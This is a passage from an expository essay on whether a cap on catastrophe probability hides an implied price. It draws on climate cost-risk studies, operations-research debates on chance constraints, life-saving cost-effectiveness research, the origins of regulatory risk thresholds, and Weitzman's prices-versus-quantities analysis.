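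Neubersch and colleagues compared the cap with the penalty for a 2 °C target met with 66 percent probability. The two policies were similar until about 2050, after which the planner with the penalty cut emissions further. The cap cost the equivalent of 1.3 percent of consumption, and the penalty cost 1.5 percent.

Avakumović's Hamburg doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis* (2025), repeated the comparison with a 65 percent target and a better climate model. In the earlier model, temperatures fell too easily after emissions stopped, which is inconsistent with the finding that warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon emitted. With the new model, emissions under the two methods differed by at most 1.3 percent and temperatures by at most 0.4 percent.

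Held had already explained why the two methods should agree. If warming depends only on total emissions, a tonne emitted in 2030 adds as much risk as one emitted in 2040. Both methods therefore spread the cuts over time in the cheapest way, and calibration gives both the same total.

The cap and the penalty lead to the same policy only under the conditions for which the economist calibrated β. Held reports that when Roth, Neubersch and Held kept the rate fixed and delayed climate policy, the policy became more expensive under the cap, because the world had less time to meet the same target. Under the penalty, it became cheaper, because the planner accepted a lower chance of staying below 2 °C. Climate risk could rise three- to fourfold if the delay lasted until 2050. So even if a cap and its implied rate lead to the same policy today, a government that chooses between them is choosing how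 to respond if things go badly.

### How much of the penalty do known damages explain?

Cost-risk analysis leaves out actual climate damage and uses the penalty in its place. Avakumović added an estimate of some damages and asked how much of the penalty was still needed to reach the target. The estimate came from a model of the world economy with 60 regions and 30 sectors, and covered lower crop yields, labour productivity lost to heat, and changes in mortality.

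With these damages included, the planner needed 42 percent of the original penalty weight to meet the 2 °C target with 65 percent probability. Avakumović concludes that the damages account for the other 58 percent of the risk captured by the target. He and Benjamin Blanz presented the work in a 2026 paper. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) gives the same figure and describes the results of the target and penalty methods as "nearly equivalent".

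The 58 percent measures how far the weight on the penalty can fall, but emissions don't rise evenly as it drops. Reducing the weight from 100 to 30 percent raised total emissions by just over 100 billion tonnes of carbon, while removing the remaining 30 percent raised them by more than 200 billion.

Avakumović also calculated how large damages would have to be for the planner to meet the target with no penalty. The required loss is 0.896 × T² percent of output at T degrees of warming, or about 3.6 percent at 2 °C and 8.1 percent at 3 °C. His formula for the three known kinds of damage gives almost the same losses, about 3.7 and 7.9 percent, although those damages supposedly explain only 58 percent of the risk. The 58 percent is therefore not a share of the damage. It seems to be very sensitive to small differences in the damage formula, so a modest revision of the estimates could change it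 a great deal.

A review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner estimates the loss from warming at about 1.004 × T² percent, which is higher than the target implies. With that estimate, the planner kept warming about 0.2 °C below the target even with no penalty. If Howard and Sterner are right, the governments' target was too lax. But *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* finds that the targets pass a cost-benefit test only if people give a lot of weight to the future and are very averse to risk.

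Calibration can't settle this dispute, because β comes from the target. If governments had chosen 3 °C, the same procedure would have produced a lower rate and a policy that just met that target. Neubersch and colleagues say their method can't put a climate target on "a more objective basis", and that only research into the effects of warming can.

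## Does the implied rate turn the cap into disguised cost-benefit analysis?

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on each harm and approves whatever brings more benefit than harm at those prices. If a binding cap implies a price for catastrophe, critics can say that anyone who holds one is doing cost-benefit analysis without admitting it. Whether they are right depends on what the holder means by the cap, and there are at least three possibilities:

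- *Shorthand.* The government already accepts a price for catastrophe. It has worked out which probability that price leads to, and it announces the probability because officials can apply it more easily.
- *Constraint.* The government thinks nobody should run more than this much risk. A rate follows from the cap and the available options, but the government doesn't endorse it.
- *Placeholder.* The government doesn't know what price to put on a catastrophe. It sets a limit that seems safe enough for now and expects to revise it.

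All three governments could have a cap of 0.0001 and approve the same version of a technology, but they would act differently if the benefits changed. In the earlier case, a new use doubles the benefit of every version. Before the change, the cap implied a rate of 200 trillion dollars per catastrophe.

| What the cap is | What the government does | Probability of catastrophe | Implied rate (trillions per catastrophe) |
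|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Raises the cap | 0.0004 | 200 |
| Constraint | Keeps the cap | 0.0001 | 400 |
| Placeholder | Reopens the question | Undecided | Unknown |

If the cap is shorthand for a cost-benefit analysis, the government has to raise it, because the larger benefits justify more risk when the price put on a catastrophe stays the same. If the cap is a constraint, the government can keep it and accept that safety now costs twice as much, since it never claimed that avoiding a catastrophe was worth 200 trillion dollars.

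If the cap is a placeholder, the doubling makes it more urgent to put a price on catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 200 trillion dollars. Before the doubling, the cap happened to be at the best level. Afterwards, the cap gives an expected value of 60 billion dollars (80 − 20), while the best choice would give 80 billion (160 − 80). The government now loses 20 billion dollars by not knowing the price, so it has a reason to pay for a better estimate.

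We should ask whether a government regards larger benefits as a good reason to raise the cap, rather than whether it actually does so. A government that uses the cap as shorthand for cost-benefit analysis might still leave it unchanged for years, because changing a regulation is slow or because it expects lobbyists to exaggerate the new benefits.

### What each kind of holder has to defend

The critics are right that a cap used as shorthand for a price is cost-benefit analysis, but their objection has little force against such a cap. Once the government publishes its price, the analysis is no longer disguised, and the cap's location is no longer arbitrary because the price determines it. The price itself still needs a defence. Treating the cap as shorthand also cannot justify an option like Middle, which is not the best choice at any price. A government that approves Middle and says its cap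 stands for a price has made a mistake by its own standard.

Uncertainty about the price doesn't by itself justify a placeholder. Suppose the government thinks a catastrophe is equally likely to cost 100 trillion or 300 trillion dollars. Only the average loss matters to expected value, so the government can use 200 trillion. Anyone who can assign even rough probabilities to the possible losses already has a price. The placeholder therefore makes sense only if the government can't do that, or doesn't trust the people who would produce the estimate.

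Of the three, only the constraint avoids the charge of being disguised cost-benefit analysis. Its holder has to explain why the limit should stay fixed when everything else changes, which many modellers regard as a defect. McCarl and Spreen's textbook chapter *Risk Modeling* (1997) compares two ways to model an investor who dislikes variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. One subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance from expected income. The other sets a target for expected income and finds the portfolio with the least variance that meets it.

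Both methods trace out the same frontier, but McCarl and Spreen prefer the penalty. Its coefficient mostly reflects the investor's attitude to risk, so it is likely to remain relevant when the returns or resources change. The right income target also depends on the returns and resources, so a target that suited one problem may be out of reach in the next. This is a good reason for someone who already has a trade-off rate to carry that rate, rather than the cap, from case to case, but it is no objection to someone who wants the limit to stay the same when the data change.

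### The dispute in operations research

Operations researchers debated this difference in the 1980s. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with *recourse* models, in which a planner makes a decision, sees what happens and then pays to correct any problems. They extended Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, and argued that replacing a recourse model with a chance constraint loses much of what made the model useful.

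Two models can give the same answer even though their economic reasoning differs. In another invented heating oil example, a company buys oil before winter at 10 dollars a barrel. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 barrels, leftover oil is worthless, and if the company runs short it must buy emergency oil at 50 dollars a barrel. Each extra barrel in stock costs 10 dollars and saves 50 if there is a shortage, so the company should keep buying until the chance of a shortage falls to 20 percent, which happens at 80,000 barrels. A 20 percent cap on the probability of a shortage leads to the same stock.

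The company could find the 20 percent only by solving the recourse problem first. If the price of emergency oil falls to 25 dollars, the best stock drops to 60,000 barrels, but the cap still requires 80,000.

The implied rate is also misleading. Reducing the chance of a shortage by one percentage point takes 1,000 barrels and costs 10,000 dollars, or 1 million dollars per shortage prevented. But the average shortage is 10,000 barrels and costs 500,000 dollars. The implied price of a shortage is therefore twice what an average shortage costs, even though the stock is exactly right. This happens because an extra barrel makes every shortage smaller, while the implied rate counts only the few shortages that the barrel prevents altogether.

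Hogan, Morris and Thompson also reviewed published applications and found little evidence that modellers used chance constraints carefully enough. They called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value for computation.

Charnes and Cooper defended their method in their 1983 *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, saying that their critics had contrived a very simple artificial example to condemn all chance-constrained programming, and that the analysis of this example was wrong. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in their 1984 *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* that the point was tangential and did not change their conclusions.

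Both sides could be right. Modellers may choose their probabilities carelessly even if one example contains an error, and a chance constraint may still be the right model for a planner who really does want to limit a probability. The criticism is most damaging to a cap meant to stand in for unstated costs.

It applies only partly to catastrophe as this debate defines it. Oil shortages vary in size, and a company can pay to cover them. If a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and nobody can repair it afterwards, the recourse model reduces to a fixed loss times a probability, which is expected value. The mismatch between 1 million and 500,000 dollars then disappears, but the changed price is still a problem, because a cap that suited last year's benefits may not suit this year's.

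### When a government would pay not to know

How a rule values information gives a sharper way to tell a constraint from cost-benefit analysis. In 1974 R. A. Blau published examples in which chance constraints gave information strange values. A government with a cap can even prefer not to learn something.

Suppose a government must choose between a project with a benefit of 60 billion dollars and a 0.00009 probability of catastrophe, and Safe, with a benefit of 10 billion. Its cap is 0.0001, so it approves the project. Now suppose it could first run a free test, with a 70 percent chance of showing that the project is harmless and a 30 percent chance of showing that the risk is 0.0003, in which case it would have to choose Safe. Testing would lower the expected benefit from 60 billion dollars to 45 billion (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10), so by its own rule the government should be willing to pay up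 to 15 billion to avoid the test.

The test would reduce the overall chance of catastrophe from 90 in a million to less than one in a million, but the rule gives no weight to reducing a risk that is already below the limit. The government could run the test and promise to approve the project whatever the result, but then it might have to approve a project whose risk it knows is three times the limit.

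Under expected value reasoning, free information never counts as harmful. If a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars, the government would approve the project whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 trillion dollars, the government would choose Safe without the test, for an expected value of 9 billion dollars. With the test, it could expect 44.7 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to 35.7 billion for the test.

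In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by giving the capped problem a utility function. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the utility problem was not equivalent to the capped one, so its good behaviour didn't refute examples like Blau's. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, used a counterexample to show that LaValle had relied on a misstated result. But *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), using one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples, found it difficult to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

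The technical dispute is about which utility functions can represent a cap, but the simple example is enough to answer the charge of disguise. A government that would refuse the free test is not doing cost-benefit analysis, openly or otherwise, though that is hardly a reason to adopt its rule. A government that uses its cap as shorthand or as a placeholder would take the test.

### The case for stating the rate

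The best argument for stating rates openly is that unstated ones differ wildly, and the differences cost lives. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to asbestos controls. For each, they calculated the net cost per year of life saved, and where they could they revised the original estimates to make them comparable. Tammy Tengs later gave some examples in *Dying Too Soon*, a 1997 report for the NCPA, or National Center for Policy Analysis:

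| Measure | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Doctors advising pregnant women to stop smoking | Less than zero (saves money) |
| Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia | $236 |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million |
| Radionuclide controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million |

Only about 80 percent of black newborns received the screening. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus plants to the screening programme would screen the rest and add 192 years of life. At $5.4 million per year of life, that money adds about three days of life for the people the plant rule protects.

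Smaller studies had found the same pattern. Morrall's *A Review of the Record* compared the risks, costs and benefits of 44 federal rules. Graham and Vaupel's *Value of a Life* (1981) found striking disparities among 57 lifesaving programmes. It also found that, within a broad range, the value assigned to averting a death usually didn't change the policy conclusion. This weakens the case for a cap as a placeholder, because a government can be very unsure what a life is worth and still see that it should screen the newborns first.

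Tengs and John Graham estimated the total cost of the spread in a 1996 study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*. They took the 185 measures with national data and asked experts what share of the people each one was meant for had received it by 1992. They then worked out how to spend the same money so as to save the most lives. Their answer would save 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives as before for 31.1 billion dollars less. (The 185 measures cost only 21.4 billion dollars a year in total, according to the NCPA report. The saving can be larger than the total presumably because some measures, like the advice to smokers, save more than they cost.)

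Most of these measures are not caps on a probability, but the waste has the same source as in the earlier example of two industries with equal caps. Each programme follows its own rule, and nobody compares how much the rules cost for the safety they provide. A stated rate does not always count against regulation, either. John Graham went on to run the White House office that reviews federal rules. Drawing on his time there, he argues in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008) that benefit-cost analysis has often protected or advanced valuable lifesaving rules, despite its reputation for blocking them.

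### How much of the waste was real?

The best-known critique comes from the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who had submitted testimony to the Senate opposing Graham's nomination. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. Tengs had said that the study assumed zero implementation for just 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 rules that never took effect as at least partly in force. No money was being spent on those rules, so none could be moved from them to other measures.

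The most expensive item in the larger study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at 99 billion dollars per year of life, was never a formal proposal. The study also listed some measures several times at very different costs. For example, it listed arsenic controls at glass plants at 2.3 million dollars per year of life and again at 51 million. The study of 185 measures listed radionuclide controls at phosphorus plants five times, which makes the 5.4 million in Tengs's example seem less reliable.

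Heinzerling's other objections concern what the studies counted. The studies left out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. They counted benefits in years of life, which favours measures that save the young, and discounted future years by 5 percent annually, so a year of life 42 years away counts as about an eighth of a year now. Counting years of life and discounting them both make controls on carcinogens look worse, since cancer mostly kills older people, long after exposure.

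She also showed that people had misused the total. Graham had called the result "statistical murder" and cited it to argue for regulatory reform, but over half of the extra lives saved came from medicine. Only about 5 percent came from controls on toxins, and less than 2 percent from shifting money within the EPA.

These criticisms seriously weaken the figure of 60,200, though Heinzerling grants that the published record doesn't show by how much. They weaken much less the finding that costs per life-year vary enormously, even if the range narrows once the rules that never took effect are removed. Tengs lists a cost of 19 million dollars per life-year for a benzene rule that the EPA adopted, and 59,000 dollars for a workplace rule for electric power that regulators considered but didn't adopt.

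Heinzerling points out that agencies often rejected the expensive rules because they thought the costs exceeded the benefits. This helps the other side, since in those cases someone had worked out the rate and the agency had rejected the rule because of it.

### Equal protection and equal price

Defenders of a cap can accept all this and still object that a single price protects some people better than others. Suppose the water in a city of a million people and in a village of a thousand contains a chemical that gives each resident a one in 10,000 lifetime risk of fatal cancer. Filters that remove the risk would cost 20 million dollars in the city and 2 million in the village.

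The city's filter prevents 100 deaths at a cost of 200,000 dollars each. The village's prevents a tenth of a death on average, at a cost of 20 million dollars per death. American agencies judge such measures using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 as 11.8 million dollars. At that price the city gets its filter and the village doesn't. A cap of one in a million on each person's risk would give both a filter.

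The villagers can fairly ask why they should face a hundred times the permitted risk just because they have few neighbours. The usual answer is that the 2 million dollars could save ten lives in another city. That answer is strong if the chemical occurs naturally and the government is only deciding whom to help, but weaker if a factory put it there, because the villagers are then objecting to what somebody is doing to them.

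A uniform price per year of life raises the same issue for age. Heinzerling thinks norms of equality weigh strongly against giving people less protection because they have fewer years left.

Defenders can add that an opportunity cost is not a valuation. Someone who pays for the village's filter gives up 20 million dollars per death prevented, but doesn't necessarily think a villager's life is worth a hundred times as much as a city dweller's. Similarly, a state that gives every defendant a lawyer spends more per wrongful conviction prevented in some courts than in others, but people don't infer that it considers wrongful convictions in those courts worse.

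Tengs relies on the same distinction. She calculates that if the country spent its 21.4 billion dollars in the best possible way, the last measure it paid for would cost about 600,000 dollars per year of life. That figure follows from the budget and the list of measures, and nobody chose it. She compares it with what people seem willing to pay, a few hundred thousand dollars per year of life, and suggests that the country should spend somewhat less. The comparison makes sense only because the cost of the last measure is different from the value people place on a year of life.

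So a critic can't infer from the implied rate how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be, but can still cite the rate and ask whether the money is well spent. A government that treats the limit as a constraint has to give some other reason for it, which in the village case is equal protection.

### A catastrophe that exposes everyone

Equal protection gives much less support to a cap on global catastrophe, because the risk does not fall mainly on one group, such as a village. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. With a world population below 9 billion, each person's chance of dying if one occurs is at least 5/9. Under this assumption, any measure that makes a catastrophe less likely reduces everyone's risk by the same amount, so a uniform price protects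 people as equally as a cap does.

Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary American value of a life to measures against catastrophe. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade, and think it would reduce the probability of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would save 181,500 American lives on average. At 7 million dollars a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is 1.27 trillion dollars, or 646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. Both figures exceed the cost, even though the calculation counts only American deaths.

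The same price can show that a cap is too loose. A catastrophe that kills 5/9 of 330 million Americans costs about $1,280 trillion at $7 million a life. On the square-root frontier, a government using that price would accept a risk of about one in 400,000, one-fortieth of the one-in-10,000 cap. At the cap, it would accept an expected loss of $128 billion for a benefit of $40 billion. The frontier is invented, so this example is not evidence about any real technology, but it shows that an unstated rate can hide recklessness as well as excessive caution.

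Part of the argument from equal protection still holds, because people who live at different times can face different risks. Under a fixed price, anyone alive after the benefits doubled could complain that they are less safe than their parents were. But the complaint isn't very strong if they share in the larger benefits.

The case for a cap is much stronger for people who bear the risk and get none of the benefit. If one country develops the technology and counts only its own citizens, as the American calculation does, it leaves out about 4.8 billion of the 5 billion deaths. A cap protects foreigners without anyone having to price their lives. A price could protect them too, but only if the government counted them, and values based on willingness to pay tend to be lower in poorer countries. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting benefits to foreigners, and point out that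 the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions.

Their price also leaves out some of what people fear about a catastrophe. They deliberately count only deaths, and argue that their conclusion holds even if future generations don't matter at all. Someone who thinks the end of civilisation would be worse than the sum of the deaths will find 1,280 trillion dollars too low, and may not know what figure to use instead. They can reasonably use a placeholder, as long as they are willing to reopen the question.

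A stated price can also be as arbitrary as a cap. Shulman and Thornley note that American researchers often cite $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year as the threshold for funding a medical treatment. The figure has no particular moral significance, and nobody has adjusted it for inflation or rising incomes since it became prominent in the mid-1990s.

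## Can a sharp line be justified when its exact place cannot?

People who defend a cap often concede that its number could have been different, but they say a rule may still need a number. Most countries, for example, let people vote at 18. Judgement develops gradually, and 17 or 19 would probably work about as well. But without an age limit, officials would have to decide which teenagers were mature enough to vote, and few people would trust them with that power.

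Ellis defended speed limits in much the same way, but his defence doesn't show that a sharp line works better than judging each case on its merits.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "do not drive above 70 miles an hour" a rule and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by whether the law is given its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards by a court, as with a standard. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to determine the right speed in advance. But drivers can then check the speedometer instead of guessing what a judge will think, and the police can prove a breach with a radar gun.

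The balance between rules and standards depends partly on how often the law applies. Suppose a rule costs 10 million dollars to write and 10,000 dollars to apply to each case, while a standard costs 1 million to write and 100,000 per case. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 100 cases. A speed limit reaches that number within hours, but a government may see only a handful of projects in a decade that could cause a global catastrophe.

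A court can't wait for a catastrophe and then decide whether the risk was reasonable, so the government has to judge projects that could cause one in advance. An agency can either check each project against a numerical limit or weigh its benefits and risks.

Weighing gives a lot of discretion to an official who already wants a project to go ahead. In the earlier figures, Bold is best if a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars, and Safe is best if it would cost 1,000 trillion. An official who can defend either figure can reach either answer. A cap removes that choice, and the agency can apply it without an estimate of the benefits, which would usually come from the applicant. Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* raises a similar concern about pollution. If an executive agency set prices while the legislature set quantities, the agency could adapt more easily, but it might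 also give in more easily to special interests.

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 trillion dollars, refusing Bold and taking Middle costs the government 19.8 billion dollars of expected value, so this protection has to be worth at least that much. Suppose officials who weigh each project usually approve Bold, but sometimes persuade themselves to approve a project with the same benefit and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, which has an expected value of −940 billion dollars. If they make this mistake in more than about one case in fifty, the government does better with the cap.

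If Bold's benefit were 10 trillion dollars, the cap would be worth keeping only if the officials made the same mistake at least about nine times in ten. The practical defence can therefore justify refusing ordinary benefits beyond the line, but not every possible benefit. Speed limits avoid this problem because a driver at 71 pays a small fine and an ambulance can ignore the limit. A cap could also have emergency exceptions, but officials would then have to weigh benefits again to decide what counts as an emergency.

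The arguments for rules also don't show that the rule should be a cap. Kaplow separates the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how simple it is. A government could adopt a rule without a cap by announcing in advance that it will count every catastrophe as a loss of 100 trillion dollars. This would stop officials from choosing the loss to suit the project, and it would have no jump at 0.0001.

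### Where one in a million came from

People often adopt well-known limits without fully deriving them. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced the origin of the one in a million limit on lifetime cancer risk that American regulators apply to pesticides and hazardous waste sites. Officials at the agencies using the limit didn't know its basis. One thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another assumed that someone had liked the phrase.

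Kelly traced a numerical definition of "safe" to a cranberry scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in the crop, and the health secretary advised people not to buy any. The government then asked the National Cancer Institute how to decide which amounts of such substances were safe. In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the institute published a method for designing animal tests. To illustrate it, they assumed that "safe" meant a risk of one in 100 million. When someone later asked Mantel where the number came from, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

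The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed this figure in 1973 for a proposed rule on residues of animal drugs in meat. The final version, in 1977, used one in a million, which is a hundred times looser. The FDA called this level of risk "essentially zero", below which it wouldn't look any further, and said it was not defining an acceptable level of residues. But other agencies came to treat it as the most risk they should allow. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile an hour is as good as parked, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit on highways.

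A de minimis figure became a cap, though nobody derived the number for either purpose. Kelly's paper also argues against strict clean-up standards, which she thinks have cost billions of dollars for little benefit, so her judgement that the number is unsuitable needs more support than her account of its origin. A review she cites of 132 federal decisions gives some support. It found that regulators in practice accepted a risk of about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the original figure.

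A defender of the cap might say that a public process can make a number legitimate even if nobody derived it. People have a reason to respect a limit that their representatives chose after hearing objections, just as they have a reason to respect the voting age. But the FDA Commissioner asked for comments on the one in a million figure and received only two. Even a lively debate would have been about drug residues in beef, so it couldn't have given the number any authority over waste sites.

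The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion among experts from government, AI companies, and the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants thought that any threshold involves value judgements, and that a precise probability can hide them. If the public takes a number for a scientific finding, few people will realise that they could object to it.

### Where one in a billion came from

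Aircraft designers work with a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, describes how British regulators arrived at it while certifying Concorde:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents per flight hour | 1 in a million | Estimate of the rate at the time |
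| Share due to the design of aircraft systems | 10 percent | Rough estimate |
| Limit for all systems together | 1 in 10 million | The two figures multiplied |
| Catastrophic kinds of failure per aircraft | 100 | Assumption |
| Limit for each kind | 1 in a billion | Equal division |

A critic can argue with each step of this derivation. An aircraft with 200 possible catastrophic failures would need a limit of half a billionth for each one. The British regulators knew that 100 was a guess, but they had found it impractical to add up every hazard. Dividing the risk equally is also a convenience, since some failures may be much cheaper to prevent than others.

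The first row also contains a value judgement, since it treats the existing accident rate as a fair standard for new aircraft. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation publication Vertical, starts from a different rate, roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four in 10 million, but regulators wanted flying to become safer, so they set the target at one in 10 million. If they had kept the existing rate, the same steps would have led to four in a billion. The final number therefore depends on a decision about how safe aircraft should be, as well as on the arithmetic.

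The aviation limit is also less sharp than it looks. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" one in a billion, and meeting that limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The limit doesn't apply to single failures, because designers must ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

The best argument for the aviation number came later, when decades of flying showed that the whole method, including the rules about single failures, produces acceptable safety. The FAA has kept the number for this reason. Nobody can test a cap on the probability of global catastrophe in this way. If the true risk is 0.0001 a year, the chance of a century without a catastrophe is 99 percent. If it is ten times higher, the chance is still about 90 percent, so a century without one would give the government very little evidence about whether its limit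 was working.

### What estimation error does to the jump

Agencies never see the true probability of catastrophe. They see an estimate, and this changes what a sharp line does. Suppose estimates are typically off by half an order of magnitude. More exactly, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale and are equally likely to go either way, a cap of 0.0001 works like this:

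| True probability of catastrophe | Chance that the estimate passes |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98% |
| 0.00005 | 73% |
| 0.000099 (Middle) | 50.3% |
| 0.000101 (Bold) | 49.7% |
| 0.0002 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 2% |

On a base-10 log scale, an estimate of 0.0002 is log₁₀(0.0002/0.0001) = 0.30 above 0.0001, which is 0.6 standard deviations. A bell curve has 27 percent of its area more than 0.6 standard deviations below its average.

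The rule applies a sharp line to each project's estimated risk, but the chance of approval falls gradually as true risk rises. The step from Middle to Bold lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, while a project whose true risk is ten times the limit is almost always rejected.

This partly answers the complaint about the jump, but the smoothness comes from ignorance, and better science would remove it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a project with a true risk of 0.0002 would pass about one time in a thousand. The agency would also still treat estimates of 99 and 101 chances in a million differently, although it knows that it can't tell them apart. An applicant who loses a benefit worth billions because of noise in the estimate may not be reassured that the rule is smooth on average.

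Noise also makes the cap looser than it appears. If every order of magnitude of risk was equally likely before the analysis, projects estimated at 0.0001 have an average true risk of about 0.00019. The average is higher than the estimate because an estimate that is too low by a given factor is further from the true risk than one that is too high by the same factor. A government that wants the actual chance of catastrophe to stay within 0.0001 should therefore reject any project with an estimate above about 0.00005.

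Real errors may be much larger than half an order of magnitude. Kelly reports that risk assessments for similar waste sites led to widely differing clean-up levels, all supposedly equal to a risk of one in a million. Those assessors can at least test chemicals on animals. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a standard deviation of one order of magnitude might be more realistic, and a project whose risk is ten times the cap would then pass 16 percent of the time.

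### The temptation near the line

The calculation assumed honest errors, but Bold's developers could gain an extra 20 billion dollars of benefit by lowering their estimate only 1 percent, from 0.000101 to 0.0001. Under a charge of 100 trillion dollars per unit of probability, the same reduction would save them 100 million. Near the line, the cap rewards a small adjustment 200 times as much as the charge does. Far from the line, a small adjustment gains them nothing under the cap but still saves money under a charge.

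An applicant can take advantage of this without lying. Suppose a developer commissions three independent analyses and submits the one with the lowest estimate. A project with a true risk of 0.0002 then passes about 62 percent of the time instead of 27 percent, and one with a true risk of 0.001 passes about 7 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

Weitzman notes that producers have an incentive to mislead a planner whether the planner sets prices or quantities, but that the planner can detect this once the plan begins if it can measure output or costs accurately. This safeguard doesn't work for catastrophic risks, because a project with a risk of 0.001 and one with a risk of 0.00001 will usually look the same until something goes wrong.

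Regulators can reduce the problem by choosing the analysts themselves, requiring applicants to disclose every analysis, or fixing the method before anyone has seen a result. They can also check something easier to observe. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required technology. A government could likewise require certain safety measures. It would then need to know how much those measures reduce the risk, but it could settle that once for everyone instead of leaving each applicant to argue it. The OECD discussion left open how to make thresholds harder to game.

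### Would a price do better?

Weitzman mainly asks whether a planner should control an activity by fixing a quantity or by setting a price. If the planner knows everything, the choice makes no difference, except in cases like Middle, where no price matches the cap. Weitzman assumes that the planner is unsure of the producers' costs and can't change the choice for some time. A fixed quantity is then wrong whenever costs differ from what the planner expected. With a fixed price, producers adjust to their actual costs, but the planner can't be sure how much they will produce.

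For small uncertainties, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The number c is how quickly marginal cost rises with output, and b is how quickly the marginal benefit falls. A price is better if c is larger than b. A quantity is better if b is larger, because missing the right amount is then expensive. One of his examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where too few would mean disaster and any extra would be useless. Another is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

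Weitzman's criterion can be applied by inference to the probability of catastrophe, though his article isn't about that. The good is safety, and its cost is the benefit that the government gives up. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, each unit of probability avoided is worth L, whether it is the first or the last. The marginal benefit of safety is therefore constant, so b is zero and Δ is positive for any positive c, which means that a price is better than a cap.

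In an example based on the earlier frontier, the government doesn't know whether a technology will turn out to be modest, with a frontier of 2000√p, or powerful, with 6000√p. Each is equally likely. A catastrophe would cost 200 trillion dollars, and the developer keeps all the benefits. The best cap is 0.0001. The alternative is to charge the developer 200 trillion dollars per unit of probability. The table gives the benefit minus the expected loss, in billions of dollars:

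| | Modest technology | Powerful technology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.0001 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Price of 200 trillion | 5 | 45 | 25 |

Under the cap, the developer takes the full permitted risk even if the technology is barely useful, whereas with the price it accepts a risk of 0.000025 if the technology is modest and 0.000225 if it is powerful.

Weitzman also weakens the argument that a cap suits a government that doesn't know how bad a catastrophe would be. He points out that a planner needs the same information to set the right quantity as to set the right price. In the example here, 0.0001 is the best cap only because a catastrophe costs 200 trillion dollars. In his formula, uncertainty about the benefit of the good doesn't affect the choice between a price and a quantity, as long as it is independent of the uncertainty about costs. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities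 across Jurisdictions*, extends the criterion to several jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose by the original formula, which matters for a risk that several governments regulate separately.

Independence might fail for dangerous technologies, since the most useful ones may also do the most damage. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 300 trillion dollars with the powerful technology and 100 trillion with the modest one. The cap of 0.0001 still gives an average of 20 billion. The best single price is now 280 trillion, and it gives only about 17.9 billion, because the developer takes the most risk in the case where a catastrophe would be worst. The cap now does better than the price, reversing the earlier result, but this doesn't apply if every catastrophe is equally bad, as human extinction presumably would be.

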